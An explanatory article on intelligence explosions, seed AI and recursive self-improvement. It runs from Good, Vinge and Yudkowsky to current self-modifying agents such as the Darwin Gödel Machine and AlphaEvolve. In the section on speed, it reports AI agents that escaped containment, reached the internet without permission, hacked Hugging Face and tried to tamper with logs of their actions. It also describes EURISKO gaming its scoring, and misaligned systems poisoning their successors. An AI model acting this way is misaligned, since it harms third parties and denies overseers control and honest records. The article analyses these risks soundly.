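# Seed AI and the intelligence explosion: self-improvement, hardware breakthroughs and bio-digital routes

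## What an intelligence explosion is and why its speed matters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapid rise in the capability of intelligent systems, in which systems that are good at designing intelligence build better designers, which build better ones again. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early thinking on the subject, includes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". For decades, mostly a few mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. It became a practical matter once AI companies started using their own systems to help build the next ones.

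People who study intelligence explosions mostly want to know whether the process would keep accelerating or soon run out of easy improvements, and how much time everyone else would have to react.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell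 them how to keep it under control.

Good (1962) had given a plainer version three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and then asking it for "a far more economical and larger machine". By "explosive" he meant far faster progress than in any science before. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting bigger. His guess for the date was 1978.

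An intelligence explosion would work as a loop. The best AI system of the day and the human researchers who work alongside it use computers and data to improve the AI's design by proposing changes, testing them and keeping what works. The resulting AI system replaces its predecessor, so the next round begins with a better researcher. Toby Ord of Oxford University points out that Good left the repetition implicit. In Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Writers on the subject call a program built to start the loop a seed AI, and the process itself recursive self-improvement.

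The current version of the argument puts more weight on the number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a workforce that grows by its own efforts. A company can copy software, so an AI system that does research as well as an expert gives its owner as many experts as its computers can run. These copies build a better system, which amounts to a larger and faster workforce, and the cycle repeats. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies automating AI research.

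Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They support one round of self-improvement, but they don't show that the second improvement will be as large as the first or happen as soon, and the easy improvements usually come first. Good knew that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, but thought it unlikely.

If there were a ceiling, he wrote in 1962, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women". It is an unpleasant suggestion, but it does show that nothing in the argument requires the designer to be a program. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the same point at more length. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

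- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge thought that the first three depended largely on better hardware, and that amplifying people was probably easier than building pure AI because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. So far pure AI has proved easier, and the evidence people now argue over comes almost entirely from AI. But any of the four could in principle contribute to an explosion, provided that each round produces something better at carrying out the next.

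### The basic terms

*Compute* is the amount of computing hardware, or of computation, available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's machines could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, if AI systems were as good as experts and cost no more to run than they do now. They allow for an error of about tenfold either way, which gives a range of two million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

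*Software progress* means getting more capability out of the same compute, through better algorithms, data and methods. One sign of it is the falling price of running a language model at a fixed standard, such as matching a particular older model on a mathematics test. That price has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the standard. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, and software for a substantial part. The distinction matters for speed because a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once, whereas a better chip usually takes years to bring into use because of the factories and construction involved.

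*AI R&D automation* means handing AI systems the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Anthropic reports that the share of its R&D work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. A fast or "hard" takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow or "soft" one lasts years to decades. Vinge had a fast takeoff in mind when he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine. If AI matched the best human experts in 2030 but did not far surpass them until 2050, the takeoff would be slow.

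*Singularity* is the most troublesome of these terms because it has both a loose sense and a mathematical one. Loosely, it means the point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to understand. Vinge described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word for ordinary technical progress. Others use it as a synonym for the intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Chalmers says in *The Singularity* is now often called by that name. News coverage also uses the loose sense. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity."

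In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a date by which a quantity grows past every limit. Exponential growth never produces one, because something that doubles every year is still finite on any given date, however large it gets. For a quantity to reach infinity by a particular date, its doublings have to come faster and faster.

A famous example is a 1960 formula that implied world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues derived it by fitting a curve to 24 population estimates spanning two millennia, which showed that growth had been accelerating. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times the formula implied: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and half a year by the end of 2025. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday, and the 1960 paper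 gave a margin of five and a half years), but the formula was serious, and its predictions were fairly accurate for a while. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says its accuracy began to decline in about 1993. People had begun to choose smaller families, which the formula did not account for.

So a curve that heads for infinity can fit the facts for thirty years and then stop fitting them because of something the equation left out. Ord expects much the same of intelligence explosions. He doubts that anyone in the field believes in a real infinity, and thinks a singularity in a model means that some factor the model omits must take over before that date. Even so, AI capability could rise by many orders of magnitude before that happens.

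### Three claims that often run together

A lot of confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one: that AI will surpass people, that AI will speed up AI progress, and that this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research repeatedly, with each speedup producing AI good enough to cause the next. If AI assistants double a laboratory's pace only once, it makes two years' worth of progress every year and, if nothing else changes, continues at that rate. Better computer chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips, but people don't call that an explosion. AI could speed up research without surpassing people. It could also surpass people without an explosion, if human engineers with more chips every year improved it at a steady pace.

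Only that last claim, that the speed-up feeds itself, describes an intelligence explosion. For Chan and colleagues, an explosion requires that AI systems be able to keep progress accelerating even if the outside supply of human labour and computing power stops growing. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, including cases where progress only runs some multiple faster and even cases where the gains soon fizzle out, but he distinguishes these from explosions.

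Good assumed a machine that beats people at everything, but the loop only requires one that is very good at AI research. Chan and colleagues think AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and would give a company that automated it a large advantage. An explosion could therefore begin while AI was still worse than people at many other things.

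It also helps explain an apparent contradiction. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026), published by the research organisation GovAI on September 28, 2026, says that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Less than three weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the paper, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He published the speech as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). He led with AI contributions to famous mathematical problems, AI-designed viruses and drug candidates, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate. These examples are good evidence that AI is starting to speed up science, but little evidence about whether the speed-up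 feeds itself, a question the paper treats more carefully than the speech.

### Why speed is a danger in itself

If superhuman AI arrived in two years rather than twenty, its benefits, such as medical cures, would come sooner. But Chan and colleagues see three ways an intelligence explosion would add to the risks, even if superhuman AI is coming anyway.

The most direct reason speed matters is that capabilities could outrun society's ability to steer and adapt. AI speeds up some things more than others. It might help to design viruses and vaccines equally well, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time. Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security because both can work at machine speed, although slow organisational procedures may still hold defenders back. Models skilled in biology could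 also arrive before the safeguards against their misuse. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

Another risk is the loss of human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice mistakes and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system, whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could then "poison" the development of its successors. Chan and colleagues also worry about systems escaping containment, and point to a recent case. OpenAI had roughly 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.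 This happened without an intelligence explosion, so it is evidence about containment, not speed. A company could also lose oversight by automating its research slowly, but speed makes the risk worse because there is less time to examine each system before it starts work on the next.

The remaining risk is a concentration of power. Checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. If the leading party's progress ran ten times faster than today's, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, and rivals who feared this could be tempted to strike first. Within a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers, and a government that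 had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also lists other challenges, including the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space.

Chan and colleagues call all of these impacts uncertain and give several reasons why they might be milder. AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. However, computer security is also where they fear a decisive military lead, so the extra time is less reassuring. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval. These delays are a strong reply to the worry about new weapons and other physical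 technologies, but a much weaker reply to the worry that people would lose oversight of research, because that research happens inside data centers.

Spreading AI capabilities widely could preserve the balance of power, but it would also put dangerous abilities within reach of more people. Advances that favour defence could even make the world more stable. AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions adapt more quickly. How much this would help depends on whether people can trust AI systems to check other AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem and add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

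## What a seed AI is

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a much weaker machine could start an intelligence explosion if it could understand and rewrite itself. He called such a machine a seed AI, and was using the term by September 1998, when he announced a half-finished design document in a mailing-list post, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998). In the plan he described in November 1999, the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

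Yudkowsky worked out the idea of a seed AI in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and in a long paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). *Levels of Organization* defined a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

### Where the seed starts

A seed AI has to be a complete mind, but it can be a very crude one. Evolution produced specialised abilities first and general intelligence last. Yudkowsky expected a designed AI to start instead with a crude general intelligence and become more sophisticated, because programmers can plan all the parts in advance. He thought the early version might be "a complete but imbecilic mind". It would need to understand what some part of its own code was for, change that part, and tell whether the change had helped, but it would not need to match its programmers.

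Yudkowsky warned that recursive self-improvement is a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to ...". An AI with little intelligence can't understand much of anything complicated, including itself, so its programmers would at first have to give it small parts to work on and clear measures of success.

For example, a seed AI might work out that one piece of its code exists to recall useful concepts quickly. It could then design a different algorithm for the job, measure how fast the new one recalls concepts and how useful they are, and keep it if the results are better. If a better memory also makes the AI a better programmer, it can return to the same code and perhaps make an improvement that it couldn't find before.

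That second improvement may not lead to a third. While the AI has revised only a few small parts of itself, the knock-on gains are small next to what the programmers contribute. Yudkowsky graded the partnership:

- The AI helps no more than an optimising compiler, a standard tool that makes programs run faster without redesigning them.
- The AI improves a handful of its own parts, which shows progress but doesn't noticeably speed up the work.
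- The AI does a significant share of the work, but people supply nearly all the creativity.
- The AI makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.

Yudkowsky left off the list the stages in which the AI equals and overtakes its programmers, remarking that the field considered the subject taboo. For an explosion, the AI would have to reach a point where, without programmers, the improvements it can see are enough to let it find new ones. He wrote that "we have no idea" where that point is.

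### Advantages over an evolved mind

Yudkowsky thought a machine would be much better placed than a person to improve itself, because people are a product of evolution, which has no foresight. Evolution can't make two changes that help together but do harm separately, though programmers do this all the time. For instance, the genetic code has 64 three-letter codons for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, but evolution can't give a spare codon a new meaning, because every gene that already uses the codon would change too.

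He listed about ten advantages a machine mind could have. Only some of them require code that the system can read and edit.

| Possible advantage | What it would allow | Does it need readable, editable code? |
|---|---|---|
| A sense for code | Perceiving the structure of a program directly, as people see a scene | Yes, if the AI is to use it on itself |
| Access to its own workings | Observing and adjusting how it forms memories or directs attention | Yes |
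| Recursive self-improvement | Returning to improved parts with greater intelligence | Yes, unless it has another way to build a successor |
| Sharing memories and skills | Passing on what one AI has learned without teaching it | No, but the AIs need compatible internal formats |
| Speed at simple steps | Billions of steps a second, against about 200 signals a second for a neuron | No |
| More hardware | Absorbing perhaps hundreds of times more computing power after a promising result | No |
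| Freedom from boredom | Long, careful work on dull details | No |

The advantages that need readable code matter most for self-improvement because they let the AI change how it thinks. The others make it faster or larger, which can still make a big difference. By Yudkowsky's figures, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold, relative to that of other primates, in the five million years that led to modern humans. If computing power for a given price doubled every 18 months, it would grow about sixfold in 3.9 years.

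Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might lack some strengths of ordinary software. A mind might run on a very fast chip and still think slowly if each thought took an enormous number of steps. The sense for code was his boldest suggestion. He compared human programmers, who lack it, to blind painters, and thought that an AI with it might beat them at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

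### Learning programs and Turing's child machine

A program can learn a great deal without being a seed AI. Yudkowsky called a process weakly self-improving if a fixed improver works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is his main example, because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains that acquire it have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. In *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002), a reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, he classified a mind that learns on top of fixed low-level machinery as weakly self-improving.

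A program that works on its own code may soon stop getting better. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the example of an optimising program applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains would stop. In his view, buying more memory doesn't count as recursive improvement either, because the system gets no better at improving itself, but inventing a faster kind of memory would count.

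Turing's "child machine" of 1950 is also different from a seed AI. Turing estimated that about sixty people could write the program for an adult mind in fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall calculated that the teaching would take less than 1% of the labour of programming an adult mind.

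Turing's child machine learns from a teacher, and Turing pointed out that its most fundamental rules would not change as it learned. Good's 1962 machine baby comes much closer to a seed AI, because its makers would ask it to design a better machine.

### EURISKO

The best-known early program to revise its own methods was EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. AM rediscovered ideas like prime numbers, then slowed down because it could invent new concepts but not new heuristics suited to them.

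EURISKO treated its heuristics as concepts that it could also explore. It stored each heuristic as a record with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how well it had worked. The program picked a promising task, applied the relevant heuristics, and raised or lowered their scores according to the results. Some heuristics worked on other heuristics. For example, if a heuristic usually failed but occasionally did very well, EURISKO could create and try narrower versions of it.

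The method had some successes. Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a national tournament of a space-combat game and won in 1981 and 1982. But he checked its output and steered it between runs, so the program didn't win on its own.

Its gains ran out mostly because the search became too hard. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1983 that AM had benefited from a lucky match between its subject and its programming language. Many mathematical ideas fit into a few lines of that language, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics take more code, and most small changes break them. EURISKO's separate entries helped, but Lenat had designed them, and new subjects needed new ones. Hall found the same limit in later programs that evolve code by trial and error. The more complex the code, the harder it is to find a useful change.

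EURISKO's scoring system was also flawed. One of the program's new rules rose almost to the top of the ratings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. This raised the rule's score without making the program any better at discovery.

Yudkowsky thought that reports of EURISKO's results might have been "mildly exaggerated", but was surprised that AI researchers had hardly reused its methods. He planned to use them himself, though EURISKO was at most part of a seed AI. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes three stages. In the first, which he called "unintelligent self-modification", heuristics that improve heuristics, like EURISKO's, run in the background. In the second, the AI uses general intelligence to understand and change its own design. In the third, it brings its skills up to human level or acquires more hardware.

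### The Gödel machine

The strictest version of the idea is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, meaning its average score over the possible outcomes. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of a seed AI.

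Suppose that a Gödel machine has a million seconds left to run and scores one point for every puzzle it solves. Its present program solves one every ten seconds, so it can expect 100,000 points. Leaving aside the time that the search itself takes, one cycle would go like this:

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its present software, its surroundings and the scoring rule.
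2. While one part of the program solves puzzles, another part searches for possible rewrites and for proofs about them.
3. The search turns up a rewrite that takes 1,000 seconds to install and then solves a puzzle every eight seconds. In the remaining 999,000 seconds it would score 124,875 points.
4. The machine must now prove that switching at once is better than continuing with the old program. This is harder than comparing the two totals, because the old program would also keep searching and might find something even better.
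5. If the machine finds the proof, it installs the rewrite, which may include a better way of searching for proofs, and the next cycle begins.

If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that should be expected to leave it worse off. But finding changes this way requires an enormous search. In the simplest version, the machine goes through every possible string of code up to some length, which Yampolskiy calls optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. If a rewrite and its proof together took only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

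A machine with mathematical insight could skip most of that search, but it would still need a precise statement of what to prove. Puzzles have a simple scoring rule, but nobody has axioms that capture what makes one AI a better researcher than another, or that describe the outside world well enough to prove how a new design would perform in it. The machine would also miss some good rewrites. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, and "this rewrite would help" could be one of them.

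Yudkowsky's early work went to the opposite extreme. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) repeated a "Law of Pragmatism" from *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, under which any form of thinking with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. This goes too far, because a machine could prove that a faster piece of code gives the same answers as the old one without proving anything about why the answers are intelligent. But such proofs mostly justify speed-ups, and a seed AI also needs new ways of thinking. More recent programs, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their changes instead of proving that they will work.

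### Is there a threshold?

EURISKO stalled, but that doesn't show that a more capable program would. Hall asked whether there is a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this hypothetical level universality, by analogy with computers, which can all run the same programs once they pass a fairly low threshold. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested a similar threshold for machines that build other machines. Below a critical size, their products get simpler, while above it they can get more and more complex.

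Hall separated this from two easier questions. An AI might be able to build its equal, as people may be able to, but nothing better. And a fast AI may not be able to keep improving. A human-level program sped up a thousand times could finish a college course in ten minutes and still have the same intellectual limits as a person.

The main argument against a threshold is that nobody has seen a system cross one. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. The self-improving programs written in the half-century before Hall was writing had all stopped improving. Another objection is theoretical. A system needs built-in assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, but strong assumptions narrow what it can learn.

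On the other side, Hall pointed to evolution, which faces the same growing search as AM and by that logic should have stopped at single-celled life. He found an argument from science most convincing. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the scientific community keeps replacing its theories, with no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. Hall concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community already has it. He guessed that the average person falls slightly short, so an AI would have to reach the level of a research scientist, and have many colleagues, before its improvement could become unlimited.

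Science is a weakly self-improving process in Yudkowsky's sense. It has accumulated knowledge and better instruments for centuries, using brains that have hardly changed. Its history is good evidence that learning can continue for a very long time, but much weaker evidence that a mind can keep making itself more intelligent. It also doesn't guarantee that progress will be fast, since progress without a limit can still keep slowing down.

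Hall expected his conditions to delay a takeoff because he thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", and that assembling a community of AI scientists would take time. But AI became good at programming early, and a company can copy a model as many times as its computers allow. If Hall was right about the threshold, assembling the community is now the easy part.

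### How the term fits trained networks

Yudkowsky imagined a mind whose designers had written its parts and knew what they were for. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose abilities are held in billions of numbers called weights. Engineers write the program that trains the network, but the training sets the weights. A language model can easily read the training program, but its weights are more like a list of the connections in a brain, and researchers can only partly work out what they do.

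The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on recursive self-improvement predicted that neural networks would have more difficulty improving themselves than systems designed to do so. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

But a model doesn't have to edit its weights directly. It can improve the training program, prepare better data, write better tools or design experiments, and a new round of training then turns this work into new weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. The process can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers working together.

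A large language model can therefore do a seed AI's job without the self-understanding that came first in Yudkowsky's definition. It relies on experiments where his seed would have relied on insight into its own design. This makes each cycle slower, because training a large network takes much longer than editing code. Anthropic reports that its AI does a quarter of the research work under high-level human supervision, which probably puts the company at the stage on Yudkowsky's scale where AI does a significant share of the work and people still lead.

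### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is harder to define when the loop is spread across a whole company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that everyone uses the term for some kind of feedback from model capabilities to model improvement, but that definitions otherwise vary widely. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any such feedback. Others apply it only if the feedback produces faster-than-exponential growth, or only if AI does the work without people.

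Imagine a company whose AI systems double the pace of its research. They help to build new systems, which double the pace again, while people still choose the projects and approve the results. Whether this is RSI depends on the definition:

- **Loose:** For *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a system has to help modify itself, keep the changes and use the revised version in later work. The company would qualify, and so might an AI assistant that keeps rewriting its own instructions.
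- **Sustained:** *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system to help produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. These gains have to continue from system to system, so two rounds would be a promising start.
- **Fully autonomous:** Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. The company wouldn't qualify.

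One person may use more than one definition. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of definitions, including some from two June 2026 publications by Clark. The one written with Favaro uses the fully autonomous definition. In the other, Clark calls that definition "maximalist" and adds a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. The imaginary company meets only the prosaic definition.

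Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the problem by asking whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues use almost the same test for an intelligence explosion, requiring AI to keep progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

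Full automation of AI research and faster progress can each occur without the other. A company could replace all its researchers with AI and still slow down if its AI didn't improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It could also speed up while keeping its human researchers. The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) is most useful for something in between, where AI improves AI in a way that also makes the next improvement easier to find. A company could have RSI in this sense for years while its progress gradually slowed.

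## Programs that improve their own code

Several programs already rewrite part of their own code and keep the changes that raise a test score. Most of them are agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step with tools such as a file editor. The ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, contains the model's instructions, its tools and the rules for using them. Because the scaffold is readable code, an agent can edit it much as Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI would edit its own code. Changing the model's weights requires training, so most systems do not change them.

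Four systems show how much the arrangements differ:

| System | What it may change | What judges a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own scaffold | Scores on programming tests | The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing which agents to develop |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Marked blocks of a program that the user supplies, and optionally its own prompts | A scoring function that the user writes | Its language models and the scoring function |
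| autoresearch (2026) | The training code of a small language model | How well the small model predicts text after a short training run | The agent itself, the data preparation and the test |
| SIA (2026) | Its scaffold and its model's weights | A task score, such as the speed of the code it writes | The task and the way of scoring it |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with experiments. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In the main experiment it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed. Each round goes like this:

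1. The system picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The best agents go on to a total of 200.

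The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents, since a poor agent may contain an idea that proves useful later. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(s − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n), where s is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks therefore starts with about ten times the chance of one that solves 20%. Once it has nine working offspring, its chance is about the same as that of an agent that solves 20% and has none.

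After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace short passages, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

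Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from the full results:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always develops the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
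| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the first agent makes all the edits matters most for an intelligence explosion, because the agents it produces improve but the editor doesn't. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference suggests that the improved agents were better at editing agents. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made all the edits.

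However, the full run cost more than twice as much as the comparison run, which came to about $10,000. Part of the difference is probably due to the full run's success, since broken agents never reach the more expensive tests. It is still unclear how far the first agent would have got with another $12,000, although Zhang and colleagues report that its gains tapered off quickly. Even in the full system, the agents only got better at carrying out changes, because the same o1 model, with the same instructions, decided what to try in every round.

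### AlphaEvolve and the models that power it

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself, but one of those programs helps train the Gemini models it runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then gives earlier programs and their scores to two Gemini models, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ideas. It runs the programs they propose and stores the promising ones in a database for later rounds.

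Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system improved a kernel, a small piece of heavily used code, that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the new version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. The system also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

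This is a feedback loop, because Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, but it is a weak one. It would take 69 successive 1% reductions to halve the training time, and faster training doesn't make a model more capable unless the company uses the saved time to train a better one.

Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its AI chips. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system also found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage in two days, work that had previously taken people months. People still decide what counts as better. In its coverage of the system's general release in July, InfoQ (2026) quotes the software company JetBrains as saying that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

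### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler system that gives an AI agent a 630-line program for training a small language model. The agent changes the program, trains the model for up to five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. As *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* explains, the agent can edit only the training file, not the code that prepares the data or measures the result.

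Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 trials in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy, an expert, had already tuned the program by hand and missed these improvements. Garry's List describes another run in which the agent kept 29 of 276 changes.

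Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies had used for years to search for better model designs. Older AutoML systems mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary search. Karpathy replied that these methods were useless by comparison because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier trials and search the internet.

Kahn's more important objection is that the agent improves a much smaller model, not itself. The process would become self-improvement if a company used the same method to train the agent's successor. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to do this by testing ideas on small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. His 20 changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, but that model was still tiny, and the training code for a leading model is far longer than 630 lines.

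### Does a better agent make a better improver?

A program could get better at its tasks every round without getting better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of work on reliable recursive self-improvement, therefore distinguishes an agent from its improver, the part of the system that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. The survey classes AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as systems that improve only their output.

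The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at improving agents, since changing an agent is a programming task. This is reasonable but does not always hold. Experiments with a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, showed that an agent's score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses agents by the estimated productivity of their whole line of descent.

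Other systems can edit the procedure they use to make edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as examples. However, these edits are not guaranteed to improve the procedure.

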